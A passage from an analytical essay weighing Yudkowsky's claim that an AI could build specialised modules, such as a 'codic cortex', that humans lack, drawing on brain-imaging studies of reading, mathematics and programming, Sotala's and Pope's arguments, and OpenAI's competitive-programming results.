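A defender of Yudkowsky's argument can still point out that people start practising with faces much earlier than with code. Babies look at faces from the first days of life and get thousands of hours of practice without anyone telling them to. Few children see computer code before school age, and no inherited tendency draws their eyes to it. The deprived monkeys, which first saw faces after about a year, never developed face areas of normal strength. If late starters in programming are in a similar position,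 they have a handicap that evolution helped to cause. But an earlier start and more practice might then overcome much of that handicap without an inherited module for code.

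## How people read, calculate and program

Reading, advanced mathematics and programming are good tests of premise 2, which holds that people perform a task worse if they lack evolved circuits for it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and Python, the programming language in most of the relevant brain studies, dates from 1991. The brain has not had time to evolve circuits for any of these skills. If premise 2 is right, even experienced readers, mathematicians and programmers should show signs of relying on circuits poorly suited to the task.

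### Reading with borrowed circuits

The area that responds to written words is on the underside of the left half of the brain. According to Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*, it is in or near the same place in all good readers, whichever writing system they use. One patient with epilepsy lost the ability to read after surgeons removed this area. Its consistent location is puzzling because the area cannot have evolved for reading, and if any part of the brain could learn anything, reading would presumably depend on different places in different people.

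Dehaene and Cohen (2007) proposed an explanation they called neuronal recycling. Evolution gives every infant's brain much the same layout and connections, which suit some areas to certain kinds of work. A new skill has to use an area that already does something similar and can still change. For reading, this is a part of the visual cortex that distinguishes small, detailed shapes and has good connections to the language areas. Practice tunes the area to letters but never entirely erases its earlier tendencies, which continue to affect how easily people learn the new skill.

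Many children confuse b with d or write whole words backwards, which may show one of these habits. Stanislas Dehaene thinks this happens because a system for recognising objects does well to ignore the difference between left and right, since a cup is the same whichever way its handle points. Children have to unlearn this for letters. A circuit that had evolved for reading would presumably not have the problem, so these mistakes are some evidence for premise 2.

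Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned the brains of 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. Literacy increased the response to writing in the left fusiform gyrus and slightly reduced the response to faces there, possibly because letters and faces compete for space. It also strengthened responses in much of the visual cortex and in an area that processes the sounds of speech. People who had learned to read as adults showed most of these changes too. People who never learn to read usually have less schooling in other subjects too, so literacy may not account for every difference between the groups.

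Blind people's brains also have areas for letters and numbers in the usual places. *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex* (Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues, 2015) suggests that existing connections determine where these areas form. The evidence on faces also points to an inherited layout that experience fills in.

People read well even though the brain has no circuit that evolved for reading. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, well above the usual speed of conversation. Most people can therefore take in language faster by reading, a recent invention, than by listening to ordinary speech, for which evolution probably prepared them. But reading depends on the older abilities used for speech, and children need years of teaching to become fluent readers.

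People have also adapted writing to suit the brain, by choosing shapes that are easy to tell apart and putting spaces between words. Programmers have done the same with their languages. A computer's processor follows strings of 0s and 1s, which hardly anyone can read, but Python lets people write instructions that look a little like English. People can therefore partly make up for lacking a specialised circuit by redesigning the task.

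### How mathematicians think about mathematics

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing in other fields. Participants listened to short statements and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about advanced mathematics and others about general knowledge, such as whether the ancient Greeks enslaved citizens who could not pay their debts. The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements and 65% of the general knowledge statements correctly. The other academics did equally well on general knowledge, but judged only 37% of the mathematical statements correctly, when guessing would give 33%.

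Mathematical statements activated areas in the frontal, parietal and lower temporal lobes of mathematicians' brains, and these areas were largely the same for algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. They overlapped with the areas that mathematicians and non-mathematicians both used for simple sums and for recognising numerals, but hardly at all with the language areas. Infants and untrained monkeys use similar frontal and parietal areas to judge how many things they see. Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics develops from this older sense of number and space.

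In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari warned that this study could not show what mathematical training does to the brain. To find that out, researchers would need to teach advanced mathematics to people who don't know any and scan them as they learn.

It is also unclear how much of the activity has to do with numbers. The areas overlap with the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many difficult tasks. Amalric and Dehaene found that even easy mathematical statements activated these areas in mathematicians more than difficult general-knowledge statements did, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation. But even an easy mathematical statement may require someone to combine several definitions, while she can answer a question about ancient Greece by remembering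 a fact. The network could be responding to the need to combine information, whatever the subject.

*The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (2023) describes a study of 28 adults who did mental arithmetic in a scanner. When they worked out an answer step by step, they used a wide network of frontal and parietal areas. When they remembered the answer, activity was greatest in the angular gyrus, a smaller region towards the back of the brain. Practice therefore seems to reduce the need for the wider network, so a person who has learned her multiplication tables no longer has to solve 7 × 8 with the circuits she uses for unfamiliar problems.

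### How programmers read code

A person who reads a program has to understand the notation and also work out what the program will do. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, separated these two tasks by presenting the same problems either as code or as ordinary English. They scanned 24 adults who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Participants predicted what each program would produce. They also memorised the positions of squares on a grid and read sentences, so that the researchers could locate each person's multiple-demand and language networks.

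Code strongly activated the multiple-demand network on both sides of the brain. In the Python experiment, 17 of the network's 20 regions responded more to code than to English versions of the same problems. The language network responded more to the English versions, and its response to ScratchJr was no stronger than its response to made-up words. It responded somewhat to Python, but familiar words were probably not the reason. Replacing the English names in the programs with Japanese ones did not change this response, even in people who knew no Japanese.

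Ivanova and colleagues found no region specialised for code. They suggest that such a region might appear only after many years of practice. The Python programmers had started at an average age of 16 and had programmed for about six years. Code-specific circuits may also exist but be too small for fMRI to detect. Alternatively, a network that has to handle new problems throughout life may be unable to commit any part permanently to one kind of problem.

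In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. Participants read short Python functions and judged whether a given output was correct. For comparison, they memorised scrambled code that made no sense. Real code activated frontal and parietal areas, mostly on the left, more than scrambled code did, even though people took longer on the scrambled code. The researchers could also tell from the pattern of brain activity whether a programmer was reading a "for" loop, which repeats an instruction, or an "if" statement, which carries one out only when a condition holds. Using activity in the frontal and parietal areas, they were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

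These programmers also solved problems in formal logic and mathematics, read sentences and did a simple test of attention. Their brain activity while reading code overlapped most with their activity during the logic problems. The overlap with the attention test was much smaller, which suggests that programming needs more than concentration. Ivanova and colleagues found more activity on the right side of the brain than Liu and colleagues did. They explain that scrambled code contains no problem to solve, so comparing it with real code also measures activity from solving the problem, which relies more on the left side.

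Neither experiment could show whether people have these circuits before they learn to program. To find out, Liu and Bedny scanned 22 students before and after their first programming course, which lasted one semester (*Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, 2025). Before the course, reading plain-English descriptions of programs already activated the left frontal and parietal areas, with different patterns of activity for "for" loops and "if" statements. After the course, Python code activated the same network, and the patterns partly matched the earlier ones.

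The students therefore seem to have learned a new notation for ideas they already had. But "preexisting" here means only that the patterns were there before the course. The university students had already followed recipes, played games with rules and spent at least 12 years at school, so the experiment cannot show which of the patterns, if any, came from evolution.

The overlap with logic is also hard to interpret, because different kinds of reasoning use different areas. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) asked people to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, for example by reversing it. Each rule could be written as a short computer program, and finding it strongly activated the multiple-demand network. When people judged whether a conclusion followed from two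 premises, harder logic did not activate this network more. Other frontal and parietal areas responded to the difficulty instead.

Kean and colleagues also tested two people with severe aphasia, who could barely understand grammar. One discovered 19 of 25 list rules and the other 39 of 40, both within the normal range. Adults with very little working language can therefore find rules much like those in computer programs. This is compatible with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's view, which Dehaene (2017) described in a lecture, that language lets people combine their older systems for number and space and go beyond the limits of each. People might need language to learn to reason in these ways as children, but need it much less afterwards.

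Together, the studies are consistent with premise 2, that programmers do not have an inherited circuit for code. They provide little evidence about whether programmers are worse off without one, because a scan can show where the brain does its work but not how much better it would do that work with different circuits.

### The multiple-demand network and fluid intelligence

The neuroscientist John Duncan named the multiple-demand network for the variety of tasks that activate it. Remembering where squares appeared, doing sums, ignoring a distraction and finding the next shape in a pattern all use much the same regions, which become more active as a task gets harder. These regions are therefore the best candidate for human brain circuits that are not specialised for any one domain.

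Studies of brain damage suggest that people need the multiple-demand network to solve unfamiliar problems. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues tested 80 people with injuries to limited parts of the cortex. Damage to multiple-demand regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge, while damage elsewhere did not. In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues compared damage to this network with damage to the language network. Only multiple-demand damage predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, although language damage made people worse at producing words quickly.

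Some researchers doubt that the network does a single job. *Naturalistic spatial education engages distinct neural processes for mental rotation, cognitive load* (2026) calls its role "poorly defined", because the regions involved often vary between tasks and may respond to effort or difficulty rather than perform one operation. This is a serious objection to calling the network the seat of general intelligence, but a weaker one to the claim that many unrelated tasks need some of the same circuits, which evidence from brain damage also supports.

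If programming relies on a network that every other difficult task also needs, a weakness in that network would make people bad at programming for reasons unrelated to code.

### The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this among schoolchildren and proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to every test. Researchers can estimate g from the correlations between tests. Suppose a vocabulary test correlates with g at 0.8 and a pattern puzzle at 0.7. If g is the only thing they share, the two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

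The correlations between test scores could arise even if people had no all-purpose mental ability, as Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose that each test score is the sum of ten small, independent, equally important abilities. If two tests share five of these abilities, their scores will correlate at 0.5. A set of tests that all overlap in this way will produce a general factor, even if no single ability contributes to all of them.

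Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed this idea in their 2016 process overlap theory. They suggest that each test needs some processes specific to its subject, such as knowing words or imagining shapes, and some broader ones, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Different tests use different combinations of these processes, but many more tests use the broader ones. In this theory, g summarises the overlap and does not cause anything.

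Under the theory, strength in one process also cannot fully make up for weakness in another. In a simplified version, a person's chance of solving a problem is the product of her chances of getting through each part. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, she solves the problem about 40% of the time. Raising one of the 0.9s to 1 would increase this only to 45%, but raising the 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to 73%. An excellent circuit for code might therefore help a programmer very little if her memory were weak.

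The general factor is thus compatible with a mind made of many separate processes. It is not evidence about circuits that everybody lacks, because test scores can reveal only differences between people. If no human has a dedicated circuit for code, its absence cannot make one person score higher than another, however much such a circuit would help.

### Comparing coding with running

On the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky said that people are "not spec'd" for programming the way they are for running and throwing. Whether this intuitive comparison holds depends on what one measures.

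| Measure | Running | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with other animals | Many are faster over short distances | No other animal can do it |
| Share of people who can do it | Nearly everyone without a relevant disability | About 0.5% of the world's population, according to an estimate that Liu and colleagues quoted in 2020 |
| When practice starts | In the second year of life | At 16, on average, among the Python programmers whom Ivanova and colleagues scanned |

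Infants practise walking far more than beginners practise programming. In 2012 Karen Adolph and colleagues watched infants aged 12 to 19 months at play and found that they averaged about 2,400 steps and 17 falls an hour. No beginner writes 2,400 lines of code an hour and finds out immediately whether each one works. Evolution probably encourages early practice in walking, as it does with faces, but a society could encourage early practice in programming too.

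The history of literacy is another reason not to conclude too much from the small number of programmers. Liu and colleagues note that only 12% of people could read in 1800, compared with over 85% today. Someone in 1800 who saw that only some people read well could have concluded, correctly, that humans were not made for reading. Yet most of their descendants learned to read well once they had schools and books.

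People also have general limits that would hold them back at programming even if they had a suitable circuit. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that they can hold only about four separate items in mind at once. They also think through unfamiliar problems one step at a time. A program may have dozens of variables, any of which can affect any other, so a programmer soon loses track, as she would with a complicated contract or a long family tree. People's skill at running does not show that they have spare capacity for code, because running hardly uses this kind of memory.

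### Moravec's paradox

A supporter of Yudkowsky could answer that computers provide the common scale that the comparison lacks. Making a machine play draughts well is easier than giving it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who explained it by evolution in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent, and people find it hard because they are not yet very good at it.

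Multiplication shows how this supports premise 2. To multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, a person has to do 100 small multiplications and add up the results, which takes several minutes. A calculator does it in a fraction of a second with very little computing power. Yet the same person can catch a ball, which requires her brain to do far more computation, also in a fraction of a second. She evidently has enough computing power to multiply quickly but cannot apply it to the problem. On this argument, she multiplies slowly because she lacks a suitable circuit.

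This is a good argument, and it shows that "capacity" can mean two things. The brain as a whole has enormous capacity, but deliberate thought has very little, and people must use it for anything they have not made automatic. However, the argument does not show that people need a separate new circuit for each domain. A larger working memory or faster deliberate thought would help with multiplication, programming, contracts and family trees.

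The argument also applies better to some parts of programming than to others. Following a program step by step is much like long multiplication, and computers do it almost perfectly. *Reasoning with programs in replay* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned a few simple operations that changed a cartoon face's hat, shape or limbs, and then carried out new sequences of them in their heads. Their performance depended on how complex the program was. A working programmer can instead run the program and look at the result. But she also has to decide what the program should do and how to organise it, which computers could not do for decades, even though they could run any program. If difficulty for machines is a sign that evolution has equipped people well, people may be better equipped for designing programs than for following them.

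### Telling a missing circuit from a limited capacity

The two explanations make different predictions, though a person could suffer from both problems at once.

| Test | If people lack a circuit for code | If a general limit holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Compare code with a familiar subject that requires equally many steps and items in memory | People do worse with code, even after equal practice | People do about equally well with both |
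| Give programmers tools that remember values for them | Many errors remain | Most errors disappear |
| Measure working memory and reasoning in people who are learning to program | These predict little of the difference in how well they learn | These predict much of it |

The last of these tests is weaker than it looks, because a circuit that everyone lacks would not affect who learns fastest. In 2020 Chantel Prat and colleagues gave 36 adults ten 45-minute Python lessons. Reasoning and working memory together explained 34% of the differences in how well they learned, language aptitude 17% and skill with numbers only 2%. This shows that general limits matter to beginners, but people with excellent memories might do even better if they also had a circuit for code.

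Ivanova and colleagues came closest to the first test by giving participants the same problems in code and in English. Participants were generally slower on the English versions, even though they had used English for much longer than code and human brains probably inherit some preparation for language. This counts against premise 2, but perhaps only slightly, because a few lines of code can replace a long sentence and so take less time to read.

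Experienced programmers may also have built part of the missing circuit through practice. In 1981 Katherine McKeithen and colleagues briefly showed programs to people with different amounts of experience and asked them to write down what they remembered. Experts remembered much more than beginners when the lines were in their normal order, but lost most of this advantage when the lines were scrambled. They had learned to see several lines as one familiar unit, much as a reader sees a word instead of separate letters, rather than having better memories in general.

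The most informative experiment would follow children who began programming as early as they began reading and practised it as much, then compare them as adults with fluent readers. If they could spot a mistake in a program as easily as most people spot a misspelled word, practice would have made up for the missing circuit. If they still struggled, researchers would have to check whether they also struggled with equally complicated problems unrelated to code, because only a weakness specific to code would be good evidence for premise 2.

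## The proposal that an AI could build its own modules

Premise 4 is that an AI with access to its own design could build the specialised circuits that people lack. Yudkowsky had held this view for two decades before the podcast. His paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written in 2002 and published in a book in 2007, discusses what he called a seed AI, a system designed to understand, modify and repeatedly improve itself. He expected a deliberately designed AI to begin as a crude mind whose parts already worked together. It could then use whatever intelligence it had to build more of itself. He thought human ancestors had developed in the opposite order, with very complicated brains first and general intelligence only at the end.

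### What evolution cannot do

Yudkowsky's case rests partly on the contrast between evolution and an engineer who can make several coordinated changes at once. Suppose an improvement to the brain requires three genetic changes, each slightly harmful without the other two. An engineer would make all three together. If each change occurs by chance in one birth in a million, all three occur together in one birth in 10¹⁸, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The real odds are better than this, since many genetic changes are harmless on their own and can persist until others join them, but the difficulty grows with each additional change that has to fit with the rest.

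Animals also have to stay alive while evolution changes their design. In the human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. An engineer could move the fibres, but evolution could do so only through a long series of eyes that each worked about as well as the one before.

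Yudkowsky argued that recently evolved abilities have a further disadvantage, because most of the brain's machinery evolved before general intelligence and has not had time to adapt to it. People think with the help of brain areas that evolved for sight and hearing, and he suspected that this was partly because those areas were already there. They used energy even when idle, so giving them extra work took little additional energy, although a designer might have built a separate system.

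Reading fits this account, since it depends on a brain area that already distinguished small shapes. The account shows that evolution's designs need not be the best available, but not how much better a redesigned mind would be, and people read very well with a circuit that evolved for something else. Yudkowsky also warned designers against tidying up the human mind too eagerly, because features that look like leftovers usually turn out to be useful. An AI that modified itself would have the same reason to be careful.

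### Why a specialised module might help

In 2012, Sotala supported the proposal by pointing out that many problems in computer science are too hard to solve efficiently in general but have fast solutions in special cases. Sorting is a mild example. A method that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs about 19 million comparisons. If the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs in one pass through the list, then write the marks out in order. This takes far fewer steps, but the program cannot sort surnames.

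Sotala concluded that a mind able to design modules for particular tasks might eventually outperform people in any domain, even without better hardware. He thought improving a module that designs other modules would have an especially large effect, presumably because every later module would benefit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He thought seeing feels effortless because people have dedicated machinery for it that doesn't use up conscious attention. They have to rely on what he called "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering, programming and business strategy. An AI with dedicated support for these subjects would have a big advantage.

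An AI could also be much better than people at programming without having a module for it, because of some of the other advantages Bostrom listed separately. It might have a much larger working memory than the four or five items he credited to people, and so grasp at once relationships that people have to work through laboriously. It could also work faster. Because brain cells are slow, Bostrom estimated that anything the brain does in under a second involves at most about a hundred steps in sequence, whereas a processor can perform billions. This limit slows people down in tasks such as following a program line by line.

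### A sense for code

The best-developed example is still Yudkowsky's codic cortex. Sotala explains it by comparison with colour vision, which has to recognise a blue object as blue in different kinds of light. Suppose blue paint reflects 60% of blue light and 10% of red. In daylight with 100 units of each, it sends the eye 60 units of blue and 10 of red. Under a reddish lamp that gives 20 units of blue and 200 of red, it sends 12 of blue and 20 of red, so the eye receives more red than blue. But a sheet of white paper beside it reflects nearly all the light, about 20 units of blue and 200 of red. Compared with the paper, the paint still reflects 60% of the blue and 10% of the red. Such comparisons let the visual system recover an invariant, a property that stays the same while the signals change.

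A code module would likewise have to recognise when two differently written programs do the same thing. Sotala's example is the Fibonacci sequence, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program, which calls itself, can find the number at position n like this in Python:

```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
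```

An iterative program repeats a step instead:

```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The module would have to work out from both programs that the sequence starts with 0 and 1, that each later number is the sum of the previous two, and that n is the position of the number to find. This is fairly easy to see in the recursive version. In the iterative version, it depends on noticing that a and b always hold two neighbouring numbers of the sequence, a pattern that is not written in any single line. They begin as 0 and 1, and each repetition moves them along one place, to 1 and 1, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. After n repetitions, a is the number at position n, counting the first 0 as position zero.

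The module would also need to identify which differences can be ignored. To find the number at position 30, the recursive program runs its instructions about 2.7 million times, while the iterative one repeats its step 30 times. That difference might not matter to a mathematician, but it would to a programmer whose website had to produce the answer quickly. The programs also return different results for negative numbers. Given −3, the recursive program returns −3 and the iterative one returns 0. People easily miss such details, and a good code module would make them obvious.

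*Sensory modality for code*, a forum post that tries to work out such a design, starts with the example of a camera above a football match between robots. The camera's software finds patches of colour, groups them into objects, works out where each object is on the pitch and follows it from one picture to the next. It discards details such as the robots' texture. The post suggests treating code similarly, by replacing each group of lines with a box labelled with what the lines do, then grouping the boxes. Ideally, an AI could write a new working program from the labels alone. But the author gets stuck on how to produce the labels, because shortening a piece of code is much easier than separating what it does from how somebody wrote it.

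No module could always tell whether two programs produce the same result. For any program P, a program that prints 0 and one that first runs P silently and then prints 0 produce the same result only if P eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs. This isn't a serious objection to the proposal, because a module that makes mistakes could still be useful, as vision is.

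### From a weakness to a working module

Knowing what a code module should do is only part of building one. An AI would have to complete six steps, and it could fail at any of them.

| Step | Building a code module | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a weakness | Notice frequent mistakes about what loops do | The real problem is memory, not reading code |
| Understand its own workings | Find out how it processes code at present | It can inspect every weight without knowing what any of them is for |
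| Design the module | Choose which features of code to extract and which to discard | The design leaves out something important, such as speed |
| Obtain data or feedback | Run programs and compare the results with its predictions | The domain has no quick, reliable way to check answers |
| Test the module | Compare copies with and without it on new programs | Harm appears only much later |
| Integrate it | Connect it to memory, language and planning | Other abilities get worse |

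The need for feedback suggests that modules would be easier to build for some domains than for others. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, made a related point by comparing the board game Go with science. A program can practise on any number of simulated Go games, because the rules determine who won, but there is no similar way to generate and score a million scientific advances. Code is closer to Go, since a computer can quickly check whether a program gives the right answer, though not whether the program was worth writing. Business strategy, one of Bostrom's examples, is more like science. A company may wait years to find out whether a strategy worked, and it cannot replay those years with a different one.

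Sotala suggested that a digital mind could test changes to itself by making thousands or even millions of copies, trying different changes on them, and deleting the copies that did not improve. This would be an advantage over people, who cannot test brain surgery on a duplicate, but the results could easily mislead. Suppose a mind solves half of all programming problems, and a million copies each take a test of 1,000 random problems after changes that make no difference. The best copy would probably score about 58% by luck alone. The mind would have to test the winners again on fresh problems. Sotala also recognised that some harm might appear only in the long term.

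Even a successful module might help less than expected, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a program runs with more processors, and the same arithmetic applies here. If reading code takes up 40% of a programmer's time and a module makes it 100 times faster, the whole job takes 60.4% of the original time, so the programmer becomes only about 1.7 times as fast.

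### Whether people already reprogram themselves

In reply to Yudkowsky, Pope argued that people already reprogram themselves by choosing what they learn from. Someone who meets an unfamiliar subject can read about it, talk to other people or run experiments. Pope thinks this choice matters a great deal, because most of the difference between a network that recognises images and one that handles language comes from their training data.

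One reader fairly objected in the comments that data cannot explain the difference between ordinary people and geniuses, since their early sensory experiences are much alike. If small inherited differences in the learning process make some people much better at mathematics, larger and more deliberate changes might do more. But those changes would not have to be new modules, because Yudkowsky's own argument about genes makes it unlikely that geniuses inherited a complete module that others lack. They may just have more of some ordinary ability.

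Another reader suggested that people can also change their motivation, for example by meditating for a couple of weeks until coding becomes as interesting as a video game. If this works, it would change which circuits they build, because people practise what interests them.

Yudkowsky's own reply dealt with a different passage. He had said on the podcast that current AI did not get smarter as it ran, and Pope had taken him to mean that models did not improve during training. Yudkowsky explained that he meant GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which did not get smarter each time somebody used it. Pope answered that this was largely a choice. OpenAI could have kept training the model during conversations, but this would have been more expensive and let users corrupt it with bad data. The exchange is relevant to premise 3 because a person's connectome changes while she works, so in this respect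 people in 2023 were better at modifying themselves than GPT-4 was.

### Whether redesign is worth the trouble

Pope accepts that some changes to the human brain would make people better programmers, which comes close to accepting premise 2. But he argues that AI systems have repeatedly improved more through larger networks and more data than through new designs. He lists many attempts at cleverer methods, such as letting networks edit their own weights, training networks to train other networks, and using simulated evolution to find better architectures. He wrote in 2023 that most of these did not work very well.

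Commenters offered two replies. The first was that neural networks themselves did not work until computers were powerful enough to make them very large, so a method that fails at one scale may succeed at another. The second was that these attempts had produced automated engineers far less capable than a human AI researcher. Premise 4 is most plausible for an AI that can design at least as well as such a researcher, so these early failures are weak evidence against the premise.

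Sotala also cites figures suggesting that better methods can matter more than better hardware. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a standard production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from faster hardware and roughly 43,000 from better algorithms. But production planning is a narrow, exactly defined problem, with a lot of structure for a specialised method to exploit. Pope's claim is about systems that learn from many kinds of data. The success of language models at programming supports him, since they learned to program without a hand-built codic cortex.

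### Knowledge of the domain and of oneself

The quick method for sorting exam marks works only because its author knew that marks run from 0 to 100. Likewise, nobody can decide what a code module should extract without understanding a good deal about code. The no-free-lunch theorem also rules out a single module that suits every possible domain equally well. An AI would therefore have to start learning each domain with a slower, more general method.

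A defender can reply that a rough understanding is often enough to build something better, as when a programmer writes a chess program that beats her. This is a good reply, but if the AI has to understand a domain in a general way before it can specialise, its general abilities determine which domains it can master. The modules make it faster or more accurate in domains where it could already make progress. Sotala's module for making modules would also have to be general, because it would have to handle code, chemistry and anything else the AI met.

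Sotala wrote that a mind must also understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. He suggested that programmers could make an AI easy to understand and let it read its own design documents. This suits an AI made of designed parts, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2002, much better than a neural network, whose weights come from training. Yudkowsky called those weights "giant inscrutable matrices" on Bankless. People have a similar difficulty with their own minds. Yudkowsky observed in 2002 that a person can remember a birthday party but not how her brain stored the memory.

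An AI may need less understanding to build a module than Sotala assumed, though. One commenter on Pope's essay noted that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, rather than heat, made it rise. Another observed that gradient descent produces capable networks without any understanding of intelligence, although it needs huge amounts of data and computing power. An AI could similarly train a new network on code and connect it to itself without knowing what each weight did.

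Neural networks also tolerate surprisingly crude changes. Pope notes that researchers can train copies of a network on separate tasks, then add the weight changes from every copy to the original weights. If a weight starts at 0.50, rises to 0.56 in one copy and falls to 0.47 in another, it becomes 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53 in the combined network. The combined network can be good at several of the tasks at once. Researchers have also joined parts of different networks without retraining them. Integrating a new module might therefore be easier in a neural network than in a brain, although combining skills that networks have already learned is simpler than inventing a new kind of module.

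### What premises 3 and 4 still need

Premise 3 is too strong, since people do build specialised circuits through practice. A clearer difference is that people cannot copy these circuits into anyone else's brain. In the passage AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom pointed out that digital minds could acquire skills by swapping data files, if the files were in compatible formats. An AI might need to build a code module only once, and every later copy of the AI would have it.

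To support premise 4, its defenders have to show that an AI can identify which module it lacks, and that building the module helps more than using the same computing power for ordinary training. Showing that an AI can edit its own weights is not enough. They could take two identical systems with equal computing power, let one redesign itself and train the other as usual, then compare them on new problems. The test would have to include domains where feedback is slow or unreliable, such as business strategy, because success with code would not show that an AI could build useful modules for those domains. It would also have to measure abilities the AI had not tried to improve, in case the new module had damaged them.

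## Whether AI systems need domain-specific parts

Engineers have already run rough versions of the comparison that premise 4 requires. One team builds something for a specific domain, such as a strategy for programming contests, and later another team tackles the same kind of problem with a general model and more training. The results give some idea of how much a specially built part is worth, but they cannot show whether an AI could build one for itself, because people did the specialising.

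### One design for text, images and sound

Pope's main example of a general learning process is the transformer. A transformer receives its input as a series of pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and repeatedly lets every piece take in information from the others. This step is called attention. The network scores how relevant each piece is to the one it is working on, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

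weight of a piece = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the pieces

In the sentence "The dog that chased the cats was tired", a network processing "was" might give "dog" a score of 2 and "chased" and "cats" a score of 0 each. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, "dog" gets 7.39/9.39, or about 79%, of the weight if we ignore the other words, and "chased" and "cats" get about 11% each. The network then blends information from the three words in those proportions. It learns from examples which pieces matter to which.

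This calculation is not specific to words. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high becomes a sequence of 196 squares. OpenAI's Whisper did something similar with recorded speech in 2022. The core of the network stays much the same, but engineers still have to make several choices for each domain.

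| Choice | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to cut up the input | Words and parts of words | Small squares of pixels | Very short slices, each described by its loudness at different pitches |
| Typical training data | Web pages, books and code | Photographs with labels | Recordings with transcripts |
| Typical objective | Predict the next piece of text | Name what is in the picture | Write out what the speaker said |

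Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared the transformer with a more specialised design. Older image networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Trained on about 1.3 million photographs, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than these networks. When it was pre-trained on up to 300 million, it matched or beat them. The built-in assumption let the older networks learn from fewer examples, but it stopped being an advantage once there were plenty. A missing circuit in a person might likewise make a skill slower to learn without limiting how good she can become at it.

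### Contest strategies against more training

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Contestants have ten hours to write programs for six difficult problems, and may submit up to 50 attempts at each. OpenAI entered a specialised system in 2024 and later gave the same problems to a newer model without that system's special strategy. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes both.

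The specialised system, o1-ioi, started from o1, a language model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Engineers gave it further training on programming problems and wrote a procedure for choosing what to submit. They split each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. The model also wrote test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave identical outputs on all of them. It then scored the groups, partly by how many tests their programs failed, and submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest part.

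OpenAI measured what each addition contributed by simulating contests on CodeForces, a website where programmers compete and earn ratings.

| System | Addition | Rating | Share of competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | None | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi | More training on programming problems | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi | Also rejects programs that fail the sample tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi | Also uses the full hand-written strategy | 2214 | 98% |
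| o3 | Much more reinforcement learning (training by reward), but no hand-written strategy | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialisation raised the underlying model's rating by 541 points, but o3, the next model, was rated another 510 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a competitor with a 510-point lead should win about 95% of the time.

The olympiad results followed the same pattern. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored about 156. When OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems, it scored about 396, above the roughly 360 needed for a gold medal. OpenAI generated only about 1,000 programs per problem with o3 and simply submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computing.

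During training, o3 learned part of the strategy that engineers had written by hand for its predecessor. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program, such as one that tries every possibility, and compared the two programs' answers on small cases.

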